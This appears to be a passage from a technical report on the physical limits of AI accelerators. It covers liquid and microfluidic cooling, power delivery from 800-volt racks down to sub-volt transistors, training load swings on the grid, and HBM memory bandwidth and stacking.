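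The liquids first used for boiling, such as 3M's Novec, are also a problem because they are mostly PFAS, the long-lasting and toxic "forever chemicals". *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* adds that immersion is expensive and hard to install in existing air-cooled halls. So immersion is more useful for saving energy across a site than for cooling the densest chips.

**Channels etched into the chip** remove most of the path between the transistors and the coolant. In September 2025, Microsoft announced tests in which coolant flowed through grooves about as wide as a human hair, cut into the back of the silicon. The heat didn't have to cross the lid and the interface layers, which "act like blankets" (Bolgar, *AI chips are getting hotter*). The grooves removed heat up to three times as well as cold plates and reduced the maximum temperature rise inside a GPU by up to 65%.

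The two results are equivalent, because cutting the temperature rise to 35% of its original value lets a chip draw 1/0.35, or 2.9, times the power at the same temperature. heise online's *Liquid cooling for CPUs* criticises Microsoft for giving only relative improvements. Microsoft's *Microfluidic cooling* (2025) does claim more than 1,000 watts per square centimetre, two to three times what standard cold plates manage, but it cites earlier research for these figures. They imply a good cold plate can handle 330 to 500 watts per square centimetre, at least under test conditions.

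Microsoft tested the etched cooling on a server running services for a simulated Teams meeting. Engineers had to make the grooves deep enough not to clog but shallow enough not to weaken the silicon, and design a package that didn't leak. They went through four designs in a year. Bolgar reports that Microsoft was still working with manufacturers to bring the method into production. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft's In-Chip Microfluidics Technology Resets the Limits of AI Cooling* lists manufacturing at scale, common standards and reliability as the remaining obstacles. The method may be most valuable for stacked chips, such as memory on top of a GPU, where *Beyond HBM-on-GPU* (2026) finds that stack height contributes most to the peak temperature.

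| Technique | Highest power density (W/cm²) | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard cold plate | about 105 on average in Rubin, 330 to 500 implied by Microsoft | mass production |
| Cold plate with computed channels | no physical test | simulation |
| Two-phase vapour chamber | over 700 | laboratory at this density |
| Two-phase immersion, plain surface | about 15 to 20 | limited by cost and PFAS |
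| Channels etched into the chip | over 1,000 in research cited by Microsoft | working prototype server |

The figures are not fully comparable. A small laboratory heater can reach a very high power density because its heat spreads into the cooler material around it, whereas an accelerator heats 17 square centimetres at once.

### When cooling falls short

The throttling GPUs at Amazon passed the usual health checks because those tests are short and mostly check for broken hardware. Liu, Patni and their colleagues therefore built a system that monitors each GPU's temperature, clock speed and power during training. It takes suspect servers out of the job and tests them under realistic loads before they return. The system raised the share of the GPUs' arithmetic capacity in use by up to 1.7 times and cut the variation in step time between runs from 20% to 1%. These gains also reflect repairs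 to network adapters and CPU settings, so they don't show how much heat alone had slowed training. Still, Amazon's engineers could find and fix the faults without new cooling technology.

The problem is harder to fix in H200 servers because their design makes the rear GPUs run hot. Moving work between GPUs helped one model but hurt another. A proper fix requires different hardware, and Rubin racks have no fans.

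Liquid cooling can fail if a pump stops or coolant leaks. When a pump stops, the coolant in the cold plate stops carrying heat away. Lu and colleagues calculate the time before the chip overheats as the remaining temperature margin times the heat capacity, divided by the heat produced minus the heat removed each second. If a 1,000-watt package and its cold plate absorb 400 joules per degree and no heat escapes, they would warm from 70 to 105 °C in 35 × 400 / 1,000, or 14 seconds. Throttling gains some time, but operators need backup pumps that start almost at once. NVIDIA's rack designs include trays to contain leaks.

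Cooling can lag behind the chips even when it is working properly, because AI workloads change their power draw within fractions of a second. *From Grid to Chip* warns that cooling loops react much more slowly, so chips may have to slow down if the software that schedules jobs ignores the cooling.

### How close is the limit?

The table gives rough power ceilings for a package with Rubin's 17.2 square centimetres of compute silicon. Each ceiling is the power at which the chip would reach 105 °C, calculated from the estimated thermal resistance. The last row assumes that etched channels cut the temperature rise by 65%, Microsoft's best result.

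| Cooling | Coolant (°C) | Maximum power (W) | Power density (W/cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present cold plate | 45 | 2,400 to 2,700 | 140 to 157 |
| Present cold plate | 20 | 3,400 to 3,800 | 198 to 222 |
| Etched channels | 45 | 6,900 to 7,700 | 400 to 450 |

From the V100 to Rubin, power density rose by about 12% a year. If that continues from Rubin's 105 watts per square centimetre, chips will reach the first ceiling in about 2029. If Rubin really draws 2,300 watts, it is already close to that ceiling. Microsoft's Sashi Majety warned in 2025 that anyone still relying heavily on traditional cold plates in as little as five years would be "stuck". Microsoft was promoting an alternative, but these figures make the warning look reasonable.

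The first ceiling is economic, since an operator can raise it by about 40% by running chillers, and better cold plates would raise it further. Going far beyond 200 watts per square centimetre probably requires boiling coolant or etched channels. Both already work in laboratories, but manufacturers still have to learn to make them reliable and cheap, and it is unclear how long that will take. If power density grows by 12% a year, etched channels would be sufficient until the late 2030s. There is a physical limit, because heat has to cross some silicon and a coolant can absorb it only so fast, but experiments have reached densities several times higher than those of current accelerators.

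For racks, the limit is mostly the cost of the building. An operator with a hall full of 15-kilowatt racks has to install pipes, pumps and heat exchangers before running even one Rubin rack. In 2004 Intel didn't think desktop buyers would accept a 150-watt processor, but accelerator buyers have accepted 1,800 watts and the plumbing it requires. Heat therefore hasn't capped the power of accelerator chips as the second premise requires.

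## Delivering power to the chip and through the rack

Power also has to get into the chip, which takes very large currents because transistors run at low voltages. Leakage keeps an accelerator's supply voltage near 0.8 volts, so the current it draws rises in proportion to its power.

### The current into one chip

Current is power divided by voltage, so a 1,000-watt chip running at 0.8 volts draws 1,250 amperes. A conductor with resistance *R* carrying current *I* turns *I*²*R* of power into heat. If the path to the transistors and back has a resistance of 100 microohms (a ten-thousandth of an ohm), it wastes 1,250² × 0.0001, or 156 watts. The voltage also drops by 0.125 volts along the path, so the supply has to provide 0.925 volts for the transistors to get 0.8.

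The loss is proportional to the square of the current, so doubling a chip's power at a fixed voltage quadruples the loss. The table uses a constant resistance of 100 microohms and a single input voltage of 0.8 volts, although memory and some other circuits use different voltages.

| Chip power (W) | Current (A) | Voltage lost (V) | Power lost (W) | Loss as a share of chip power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
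| 700 | 875 | 0.09 | 77 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 1,250 | 0.13 | 156 | 16% |
| 1,800 | 2,250 | 0.23 | 506 | 28% |
| 2,300 | 2,875 | 0.29 | 827 | 36% |

Designers would not build the chips in the lower rows this way. To keep the loss at 5% for an 1,800-watt chip, they would have to reduce the resistance to about 18 microohms.

Power was much easier to deliver to the Pentium 4, which drew 96 amperes at 115 watts and about 1.2 volts, or 86 amperes per square centimetre of silicon. Rubin has almost the same power density but a lower voltage, so it draws about 130 amperes per square centimetre.

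### Moving the regulators under the package

Engineers avoid most of the loss by carrying power at a higher voltage and converting it as late as possible. In NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack, power reaches the circuit board that holds the GPUs at 50 volts. Converters on the board lower it to 12 volts, and voltage regulators then lower it to about 1. The previous generation's board received 12 volts. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) calculate in *Vera Rubin* that a board drawing 4,800 watts needs 400 amperes at 12 volts but only 96 at 50, which cuts the loss in the same conductor by a factor of 17.

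The final stretch carries power to the chip at under 1 volt. Regulators have traditionally sat on the board beside the package, so the full current had to travel sideways through the board. *Toward Multi-kW Power Delivery Methodologies for Advanced 3D Heterogeneous Integration* (Yue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift to vertical power delivery, which puts the regulators directly beneath the package. If this cut the resistance from 100 microohms to 30, delivering power to a 1,000-watt chip would waste 47 watts instead of 156.

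Some designs go further and put the last regulators inside the package, which Yue and colleagues describe as turning the "last inch" of power delivery into a "last millimeter". But a regulator needs inductors or capacitors to store energy between switching cycles, and good inductors are hard to build in the silicon layer that often connects the dies. Regulators also produce heat. At 90% efficiency, roughly the goal Yue and colleagues set for the whole delivery system, a 1,000-watt chip needs 1,111 watts, and the extra 111 watts heat the equipment around it.

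Designers must also choose the input voltage of the last regulator. A lower voltage makes that regulator smaller and more efficient but raises the current in the wires leading to it. The usual value is 12 volts, though recent research designs use 1.8 to 6.75 volts.

### Voltage droop

A chip's demand for current can also jump within nanoseconds, as when thousands of multipliers start work at once, but a regulator's inductors let its current rise only gradually. Capacitors on the die and in the package supply the difference until the regulator catches up, but the voltage at the transistors still dips, which engineers call droop.

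The wires add to the voltage drop because they have inductance, which opposes any change in current. The voltage lost is the inductance times the rate at which the current changes. If the current rises by 500 amperes in 100 nanoseconds through 10 picohenries, a very small inductance, the voltage at the transistors drops by 50 millivolts.

A lower voltage slows the circuits, so a droop can cause errors. Designers set the supply voltage high enough for the worst droop, and the chip uses more power as a result, even when there is no droop. If a chip needs 0.75 volts at its clock speed and its voltage can droop by 50 millivolts, it has to run at 0.80 volts, which raises its switching power by (0.80/0.75)² − 1, or 14%.

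### Power wiring on the back of the chip

Inside the die, power has traditionally come down from the top through 15 or more layers of metal that also carry signals. The lowest layers are very thin and have high resistance. Back-side power delivery moves the power wiring to the other face of the silicon, where the wires can be thicker and the path to the transistors is short.

In Semiconductor Engineering's *Backside Power Delivery Creates Fab Tool, Thermal Dissipation Barriers*, Dan Dechene of IBM Research says that published results on backside power delivery agree with IBM's own tests. The published results show 20 to 30% less voltage lost in the wiring, clock speeds 2 to 6% higher, and processor cores 5 to 15% smaller. If a chip running at 0.8 volts lost 50 millivolts in its wiring, cutting that loss by a quarter would let designers lower the supply voltage by 12.5 millivolts and save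 about 3% of switching power.

Intel is producing chips with PowerVia, its version of backside power delivery, on its 18A process. TSMC plans to introduce its own version with A16, the successor to its 2-nanometre process, and Samsung plans to introduce one at 2 nanometres. Rubin uses a 3-nanometre process, so the leading accelerators still receive power through the front of the chip.

Back-side wiring makes cooling harder. To reach the transistors from behind, the manufacturer grinds the wafer down from over 700 micrometres to between 1 and 3. Silicon conducts heat about 100 times as well as the silicon dioxide between the wires, and with most of the silicon gone, heat from a busy circuit can't spread sideways. The heat also has to pass through the signal wiring and a bonding layer to reach the cold plate.

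imec (2025), a Belgian research centre, puts the resulting rise at up to about 14 °C. This comes from simulations of a server CPU, and it applies to hot spots. Simulations at a Taiwanese university, which Semiconductor Engineering also reports, gave a larger difference, with a maximum of 80 °C instead of 57. Designers can easily miss the problem. *Thermal Implications of Non-Uniform Power in BSPDN-Enabled 2.5D/3D Chiplet-based Systems-in-Package* (2025) finds that models which spread the power evenly over the chip give much milder results than detailed maps.

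Rubin has about 60 °C between its coolant and its throttling temperature. If a successor with back-side wiring ran 14 °C hotter at the same power, its maximum power with the same cooling would fall by almost a quarter, from 2,400–2,700 watts to roughly 1,800–2,100. A few per cent more clock speed would not make up for that. Chipmakers can recover some of the lost power by adding metal to the back to spread the heat and using bonding materials that conduct heat better, such as aluminium nitride. But an accelerator near its thermal limit may gain less from back-side wiring than a CPU does.

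### From 54 volts to 800

Power enters an AI rack as alternating current at 415 to 480 volts. Power supplies in the rack convert it to direct current at about 54 volts and feed it into a busbar, a thick copper bar that runs the height of the rack. The busbar in a Blackwell rack can carry 2,900 amperes, or about 145 kilowatts at 50 volts. The busbar in a Vera Rubin rack can carry over 5,000 amperes and needs liquid cooling.

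A 600-kilowatt rack would need about 11,000 amperes at 54 volts but only 750 at 800 volts. In a busbar with a resistance of 10 microohms, the loss would be 1,235 watts at 54 volts and under 6 watts at 800. The main reason to change to the higher voltage is to free space for GPUs, since even the larger loss is only 0.2% of the rack's power. Chu and colleagues describe power shelves that each supply 110 kilowatts and take up three rack units. Six of them plus a spare would fill 21 units, half of a standard 42-unit rack.

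At 800 volts, the conversion from alternating current can move out of the rack. NVIDIA says 800-volt direct current also carries 85% more power through the same conductor than 415-volt alternating current, and needs 45% less copper. That saving applies to the wiring between racks. Inside the rack, the current drops by a factor of 15, but only if the 800 volts go all the way to the compute boards.

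*800 VDC Architecture*, a 2026 NVIDIA white paper by Huntington and Tu, describes a separate power rack that converts alternating current to 800 volts and sends it to the compute rack next door, where more power supplies lower it to 54 volts for the existing busbar. This frees some space but adds a conversion. If that conversion were 98% efficient, a 600-kilowatt rack would lose 12 kilowatts to it, about ten times what its busbar would lose at 54 volts.

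In the planned Kyber rack, a single converter beside each GPU will lower the voltage by a factor of 64, from 800 volts to about 12. NVIDIA's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories* claims that this takes 26% less area than converting in several steps. The 12 volts must still be converted to under 1 volt.

**Safety.** Alternating current repeatedly falls to zero, which helps to put out an electric arc. Direct current doesn't, so an arc across a loose connector or a plug pulled out under load can keep burning. Huntington and Tu's design uses a method from electric-car chargers. The connector locks mechanically, and unlocking it opens an upstream switch that cuts the power, so nobody can unplug a live cable.

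The choice of breaker is less settled. Mechanical breakers are available now but can take about 20 milliseconds to clear a fault. Solid-state breakers, which interrupt the current with semiconductors, take less than one millisecond. NVIDIA is concentrating on two sizes, 125 amperes for today's racks and 1,250 amperes for future ones. It expects most breakers to be mechanical at first because solid-state ones still lack certification and a mature supply chain. Engineers are still comparing four ways to ground the system. Some keep the fault current so small that it is hard to detect, while another allows a large and dangerous current.

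NVIDIA is introducing 800 volts in stages, according to Huntington and Tu:

| Step | What converts to 800 volts | Planned date |
|---|---|---|
| Power rack | a rack beside the compute racks, about 660 kW | production from the third quarter of 2026 |
| Row | a power centre at the end of a row, up to 2 MW | third quarter of 2027 at the earliest |
| Direct conversion for a data hall | a solid-state transformer connected to the 34.5-kilovolt supply | about 2029 |

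NVIDIA's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture* says that more than 80 manufacturers are building products for the system, which NVIDIA is developing with Google and Microsoft. For now, most of the data centre stays on alternating current. NVIDIA's roadmap also still includes a 54-volt system with liquid-cooled power shelves that supplies up to 570 kilowatts to one rack, nearly as much as the Kyber mock-up of 2025 would have drawn.

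### Why a whole site's power swings

Training creates a different problem for the power supply. GPUs working on one model compute and exchange results in step, so their power draw rises and falls together. Each GPU draws close to its thermal design power while computing, but its draw can fall nearly to the idle level during the exchange.

For an H100, that means a drop from 700 watts to about 100. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) divides the difference by a power-supply efficiency of 90% to get a swing of 667 watts per GPU at the grid. If 100,000 GPUs move together, the site's load swings by 67 megawatts. In an ordinary cloud data centre, millions of unrelated jobs start and stop at different times, so the total load changes slowly.

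Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025) studied these power swings for Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*. In a large training job they measured, most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 hertz, or from one swing every five seconds to three every second. Power plants can't change their output that quickly. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a job on 50,000 GPUs whose power draw falls from 35 megawatts to 7. A fast gas turbine changes its output by 10 to 20 megawatts a minute, so it would need about one and a half to three minutes to adjust.

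Repeated power swings can also match a natural frequency of the grid. Long transmission lines can oscillate at below 1 hertz, and the shafts of large turbines twist at about 7 hertz and above. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) notes that training can also produce faster fluctuations of 5 to 30 hertz, which overlap with the range for turbine shafts. In January 2019 a faulty power plant in Florida set off an oscillation of about 200 megawatts that spread across the eastern United States. Choukse and colleagues say it caused no serious disruption, while Jensen and colleagues say it damaged generators hundreds of miles away. Either way, a utility has good reason to refuse a customer whose load swings at these frequencies.

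### Smoothing the swings

The simplest remedy is to keep the GPUs busy. Choukse and colleagues built a program called Firefly that runs filler matrix multiplications whenever real work drops off. It slowed training by less than 5%, but it needed CPU cores to check each GPU's activity every millisecond, and a crash in Firefly could bring down the training job.

Meta has since used a simpler version on a cluster of 83,000 GPUs in GB200 modules. Its filler program runs all the time and backs off when its own instructions start to take longer, a sign that the real work needs the hardware. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filler eliminated the training pulses and slowed applications by less than 3%. The filler can waste nearly 800 watts per GPU.

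NVIDIA built a similar function into the GB200's hardware. The operator sets a minimum power and a maximum rate of change, and the GPU burns extra power when its draw would otherwise fall below the minimum. In a simulation by Choukse and colleagues, setting the minimum at 90% of thermal design power increased energy use by 10.5%. Even then, a GPU's power can vary between 90% and 110% of its rating. If a utility allowed a 100-megawatt job to vary by only 10 megawatts, this function alone could not meet the limit.

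**Storing energy** avoids the waste. A capacitor or battery charges when the GPUs pause and discharges when they resume. Each 18.3-kilowatt power supply in NVIDIA's new power rack stores 1,200 joules, enough to sustain its full output for 66 milliseconds. This smooths the fastest changes, but many pauses in training last longer.

Longer pauses need batteries, but small ones are enough. If Jensen and colleagues' 50,000-GPU job paused for two seconds, a battery would have to absorb 28 megawatts for that time, or about 16 kilowatt-hours, which is less than an electric car's battery holds. When the job ended, the battery would have to absorb about 440 kilowatt-hours to bring the load down at 15 megawatts a minute. Choukse and colleagues therefore recommend using rack storage for the regular swings and letting the GPUs burn power during the rare long ramps.

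Jensen and colleagues built a 10-kilowatt prototype that combines a filter for fast changes in power with a battery for slow ones. When the rack's power fell by 80% within milliseconds, the load on the grid side fell gradually over tens of seconds, without any change to the training software. The design would still have to be scaled up 60-fold for a 600-kilowatt rack. Large site-wide batteries are already in use, and *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) cites a manufacturer's installation that reduced power variability by 70%. But a battery at the edge of the site does not smooth the load on the transformers and cables inside it.

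### Getting more computing from a fixed supply

An operator with a fixed amount of power has to decide how much each GPU may use. Ardestani and colleagues projected that lowering a GB200's limit from 1,200 watts to 1,000 would reduce its speed by only 5%. The operator could then use the saved power to run more GPUs, and the whole cluster would do 9% more work. Meta planned for 960 watts per GPU, then measured the finished cluster and raised the limit to 1,020.

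The same choice explains Rubin's two power ratings. Chu and colleagues report that 1,800 and 2,300 watts are settings for the same chip. The higher setting raises the rack's power by 20% but its performance by much less.

Power also goes unused because the load is never perfectly balanced across a building's equipment. Meta's main switchboards had an average of 160 kilowatts to spare, but 13% of them had less than 50. A training job runs at the speed of its slowest GPU, so the switchboard with the least spare power limits the whole job. Ardestani and colleagues estimate that this imbalance leaves 5 to 10% of the power unused.

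Meta wrote a program called Dimmer to use more of the available power safely. When a switchboard or panel reaches 97% of its limit, Dimmer lowers the power of the GPUs on that equipment, sparing the largest training jobs where possible. It averages the readings over seven seconds because circuit breakers tolerate short overloads. A main switchboard can run 20% over its limit for about 45 seconds before it trips.

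NVIDIA sells DSX MaxLPS, a site-wide system that moves power between racks as their needs change. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia touts benefits of its DSX MaxLPS site power management approach* describes NVIDIA's performance figures for a 100-megawatt site as estimates, not measurements. Meta's results are better evidence and suggest gains of several per cent, along with fewer interruptions.

### Which of these limits are physical?

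| Limit | Nature of the limit | Answer | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current into a single layer of dies | physical loss, but designers can shorten the path | regulators under the package, back-side wiring | Intel makes chips with back-side wiring; TSMC plans to |
| Current into stacked dies | physical, with little room for more connections | regulators inside the package | research |
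| Current in the rack | space and cost | liquid-cooled busbars, 800 volts | liquid-cooled busbars in Vera Rubin; first 800-volt racks due in production |
| Load swings | the timing of the work | filler work, minimum power settings, batteries | in use, with some wasted energy |

A one-megawatt rack at 800 volts would draw 1,250 amperes, the same current as a single 1,000-watt chip at 0.8 volts. Engineers can raise the voltage everywhere except at the transistors, so power is hardest to deliver over the last few millimetres before them.

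No physical law sets a maximum current for a chip, but resistance makes each increase harder to deliver than the last. If the voltage stays the same, designers have to halve the resistance each time they double the power to keep the same percentage from being lost. They can do this fairly easily for a flat chip, because a larger die also has room for more connections underneath. Stacking dies increases the power without making room for more connections. Yue and colleagues expect stacked systems to reach as much as 10 watts per square millimetre, about ten times the density of current chips, with roughly the same number of power connections, and they know of no general solution.

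Power delivery raises the cost of the accelerators now on sale but doesn't cap their performance. The second premise is more likely to hold for stacked chips, which designers want mainly because they would bring memory closer to the arithmetic circuits.

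## Memory bandwidth and the heat of stacked memory

Data supply is the third possible limit on a chip, after heat and power delivery, and it usually already sets the speed at which a model generates text.

### The memory wall and the roofline

William Wulf and Sally McKee coined the term "memory wall" in 1995, and *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao et al., 2024) retells their reasoning. Suppose a processor handles one piece of data per clock cycle and finds 80% of its data in its cache. It fetches the other 20%, or one piece in five, from main memory. If a fetch takes more than five cycles, the processor has to wait, and faster arithmetic doesn't help. The memory wall limits a program's speed, and whether a chip hits it depends on the program.

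The roofline model predicts which programs are affected:

attainable speed = the lesser of (peak arithmetic speed) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Attainable speed rises in proportion to arithmetic intensity, then levels off where arithmetic intensity equals peak speed divided by bandwidth. NVIDIA rates Rubin at 17.5 × 10¹⁵ dense 8-bit operations per second and 19.2 terabytes per second of bandwidth, so its speed levels off at 911 operations per byte. A program that does only 100 operations per byte can reach at most 1.9 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 11% of the peak.

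Multiplying two large matrices has an arithmetic intensity well above 911. If each has *n* rows and *n* columns, the job takes 2*n*³ operations, and the chip moves 3*n*² numbers (two inputs and a result). With one byte per number, the arithmetic intensity is 2*n*/3, or about 2,700 for *n* = 4,096. This is the best case, in which the chip never fetches the same number twice. Multiplying a matrix by a single column of numbers takes only 2*n*² operations, but the chip still has to read all *n*² numbers in the matrix, so the arithmetic intensity is about 2, however large the matrix.

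### Generating text one token at a time

A language model answers a prompt in two phases. In prefill, the chip processes all the prompt's tokens together, multiplying matrices by matrices. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. For a single user, decode therefore multiplies matrices by vectors.

A model with 70 billion weights takes up 70 gigabytes at 8 bits each. To generate one token, the GPU reads every weight and does one multiplication and one addition with it. On a Rubin GPU, the reading takes 3.6 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 8 microseconds, so the GPU can generate at most 274 tokens per second and uses 0.2% of its peak arithmetic rate. Doubling the memory bandwidth would double the GPU's speed, but faster arithmetic would gain almost nothing.

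Operators improve on this by batching, or generating tokens for many users at once, so that the GPU reads each weight once and uses it for everyone in the batch. The table assumes that reading and arithmetic overlap perfectly.

| Users in the batch | Reading weights (ms) | Arithmetic (ms) | Tokens per second, total | Tokens per second, each user | Share of peak arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
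| 1 | 3.6 | 0.008 | 274 | 274 | 0.2% |
| 32 | 3.6 | 0.26 | 8,800 | 274 | 7% |
| 256 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 70,000 | 274 | 56% |
| 456 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 125,000 | 274 | 100% |
| 1,024 | 3.6 | 8.2 | 125,000 | 122 | 100% |

Arithmetic becomes the limit at 456 users. But the table leaves out the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for every earlier token in a conversation. The GPU reads the cache again for each new token, and every user has a separate one, so batching doesn't reduce the cache reads per user.

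Suppose the cache takes 0.16 megabytes per token, a plausible figure for a model of this size. A conversation of 8,000 tokens then needs about 1.3 gigabytes. Rubin has 218 gigabytes left after storing the weights, enough for about 170 users, so it runs out of memory long before it reaches 456. Each step reads the whole memory, which takes 15 milliseconds, so each user gets 67 tokens per second and the arithmetic on the weights uses only 9% of the peak.

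Gholami and colleagues measured a similar effect on an Intel CPU with two older language models of nearly the same size. BERT-Base processes a whole text at once, while GPT-2 generates text one token at a time. The two needed about the same number of operations, but GPT-2 took much longer.

Training is much closer to prefill. The whole text is known in advance, so a GPU can use each weight for thousands of tokens at a time. With 8,000 tokens, it does 16,000 operations per byte of 8-bit weights in the forward pass, far above the 911 that Rubin needs. Some steps, such as updating the weights, do little arithmetic per byte, but most of the computation is large matrix multiplications.

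### Arithmetic against bandwidth

Gholami and colleagues found that the peak arithmetic speed of server hardware tripled every two years for two decades, while memory bandwidth grew 1.6-fold every two years. In total, arithmetic sped up about 60,000 times and memory bandwidth about 100 times. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) gives a narrower gap for 47 AI accelerators, with arithmetic speed doubling every 2.3 years and bandwidth about every four.

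The ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth doubles every 2.2 years at Gholami and colleagues' rates, but takes more than five years to double at Epoch AI's. Much of the difference is probably because Epoch AI's arithmetic trend counts only ordinary 32-bit operations, leaving out matrix units and narrower formats.

Ma and Patterson (2026), two Google engineers, expect the gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth to keep widening. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, they note that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while bandwidth rose 17-fold. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 16-bit arithmetic speed grew about sevenfold from the A100 to the B200, while bandwidth grew about fourfold.

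The latest chips only partly fit this trend. The next table shows how many tokens a GPU must process each time it reads the weights before arithmetic becomes the limit. The bandwidth figures for the H100 and Blackwell come from *Another Giant Leap* (Patel, Nishball and Chen, 2025). The arithmetic figure for Blackwell is for the B200.

| GPU | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Tokens needed at 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
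|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 3.4 | 291 | 291 | not supported |
| Blackwell | 8.0 | 275 | 275 | 275 |
| Rubin | 19.2 | 208 | 456 | 456 |

Since 2022, memory bandwidth has grown 5.6-fold, while arithmetic throughput has grown 4-fold at 16 bits and 8.8-fold at 8 bits. A larger share of the 8-bit arithmetic therefore goes unused when the batch is small. Rubin's memory improved quickly, so the gap comes from NVIDIA putting most of the chip's new arithmetic into narrow formats.

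From the H100 to Rubin, memory bandwidth doubled about every 1.6 years. Part of the increase came from using eight HBM stacks instead of five, but bandwidth per stack also rose 3.5-fold. HBM has kept getting faster since chipmakers adopted it, so Dettmers's description of it as a one-time gain fits only the initial switch.

### What limits HBM

An HBM stack sends its data through short, dense wiring that crosses the edge of the compute die. Electronic Design's *HBM4 and SPHBM4* describes packages with four stacks per compute die, two on each long edge. The dies are already about as large as chip-printing equipment allows, and smaller transistors let a die do more arithmetic without lengthening its edge. Links to other GPUs also need edge space, and *Beyond HBM-on-GPU* points out that memory stacks crowd them out.

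With the edge nearly full, manufacturers have to get more data out of each stack. Ma and Patterson list the maximum figures for each generation:

| Generation | Year | Data pins | Gigabits per second per pin | Gigabytes per second per stack | Most dies per stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 1,024 | 1.0 | 128 | 4 |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 1,024 | 2.4 | 307 | 8 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 | 12 |
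| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,024 | 9.8 | 1,254 | 16 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 8.0 | 2,048 | 16 |

JEDEC, the body that sets memory standards, published the HBM4 speed in 2025. Eight stacks at that speed would give Rubin 16.4 terabytes per second. Rubin's bandwidth is higher than that, so its memory has to run about 17% faster than the standard, at 9.4 gigabits per second per pin.

Tom's Hardware's *HBM4 mass production delayed as Nvidia pushes memory specs higher* reports that NVIDIA asked for even more, over 11 gigabits per pin, and that all three manufacturers had to rework their designs. Higher pin speeds strain the base die, the logic chip at the bottom of each stack, and produce more heat. Windows Report's *NVIDIA Reportedly Reduces Rubin HBM4 Bandwidth Target Amid Supply Constraints* says that NVIDIA cut Rubin's bandwidth target from 22 terabytes per second to about 20 because suppliers were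 struggling to reach it.

The shortfall looks like a delay. By June 2026, SK hynix was already showing a stack of the next type, HBM4E, with a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second (Mujtaba, 2026, *SK Hynix Previews HBM4E Memory at Computex*). Tom's Hardware's *Samsung teases new HBM5 with twice the performance of HBM4E* suggests that Samsung may double the number of data connections again, to 4,096.

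Taller stacks hold more data but don't deliver it faster, because all the dies in a stack share one connection to the GPU. The extra capacity still helps indirectly by leaving room for more users' caches. But a stack can be no taller than 775 micrometres (Tom's Hardware, *SK hynix pushes hybrid bonding HBM5 as AI memory hits 775-micron ceiling*, 2026), so the dies in a taller stack must be thinner, which makes them harder to handle.

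Taller stacks are also expensive. Ma and Patterson report that the price of HBM per gigabyte rose 35% from 2023 to 2025, while the price of ordinary DDR4 memory fell by almost half between 2022 and 2025. Wang (2026) writes in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* that NVIDIA is moving its next accelerator from 12 dies per stack to 8, which would cut capacity by a third if the dies stayed the same.

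Moving data also takes a lot of energy. Ma and Patterson give a rough figure of 40 watts for an HBM4 stack that delivers 1,638 gigabytes per second, or about 3 picojoules per bit (24 per byte). At full bandwidth, Rubin's memory would therefore use about 470 watts, a quarter of the package's 1,800 watts. Reading one byte takes about as much energy as 240 of Rubin's 8-bit operations.

HBM also tolerates less heat than logic. The charges that store its bits leak faster when it is hot, so it has to refresh them more often, and it can't deliver data while refreshing. Ray, Karfakis and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, model this in *Thermally-Aware System-Technology Co-Optimization for AI Systems*, assuming that the memory refreshes twice as often above 85 °C and four times as often above 95 °C. In their model, bandwidth falls to 91% of normal above 85 °C and 73% above 95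 °C. Rubin's compute dies don't throttle until about 105 °C, but its memory would have lost over a quarter of its bandwidth at that temperature.

### Putting the memory on top of the GPU

Stacking memory directly on the GPU would remove the edge limit, because connections could cover the whole face of the die. The wires would also be shorter and use less energy. But the GPU's heat would then have to escape through the memory.

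imec simulated such a package in 2025, with four HBM stacks of 12 dies each on top of one GPU and the cooling above them. Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec mitigates thermal bottleneck in 3D HBM-on-GPU architectures* (2025) reports that the GPU reached 141.7 °C. With the same cooling and the memory beside the GPU, it reached only 69.1 °C.

imec then brought the stacked version down to 70.8 °C with several changes, including merging the memory stacks, cooling the package from both sides and slowing the GPU. Halving the GPU's clock speed took the peak from 120 °C to below 100 °C, but slowed training by 28%. A half-speed GPU would normally lose far more than that on pure arithmetic, so much of each training step must depend on something other than the clock. imec says the stacked package still does more work for its area than the conventional one.

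Ray and colleagues found a smaller penalty. In their simulations, heat reduced performance by 1 to 2% with the memory beside the GPU and by 10 to 18% with the two stacked. The stacked system was still faster overall because they assumed it had four times the bandwidth. Putting the GPU above the memory, next to the cooling, improved performance by up to 3.7%, and better cooling almost eliminated the throttling.

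But their results are probably too favourable for current chips. The simulated GPU was based on the A100 and dissipated 370 watts over about 8.3 square centimetres, or 45 watts per square centimetre. Rubin's compute dies have about twice that power density.

In imec's 2026 study *Beyond HBM-on-GPU*, the memory dies stand on edge above the GPU, with strips of silicon, copper or diamond between them to carry heat upwards. With silicon strips and the same capacity as the stacked HBM, this arrangement lowered the peak temperature from 121.7 to 103.4 °C. Each die has its own connection to the GPU, so adding dies also adds bandwidth.

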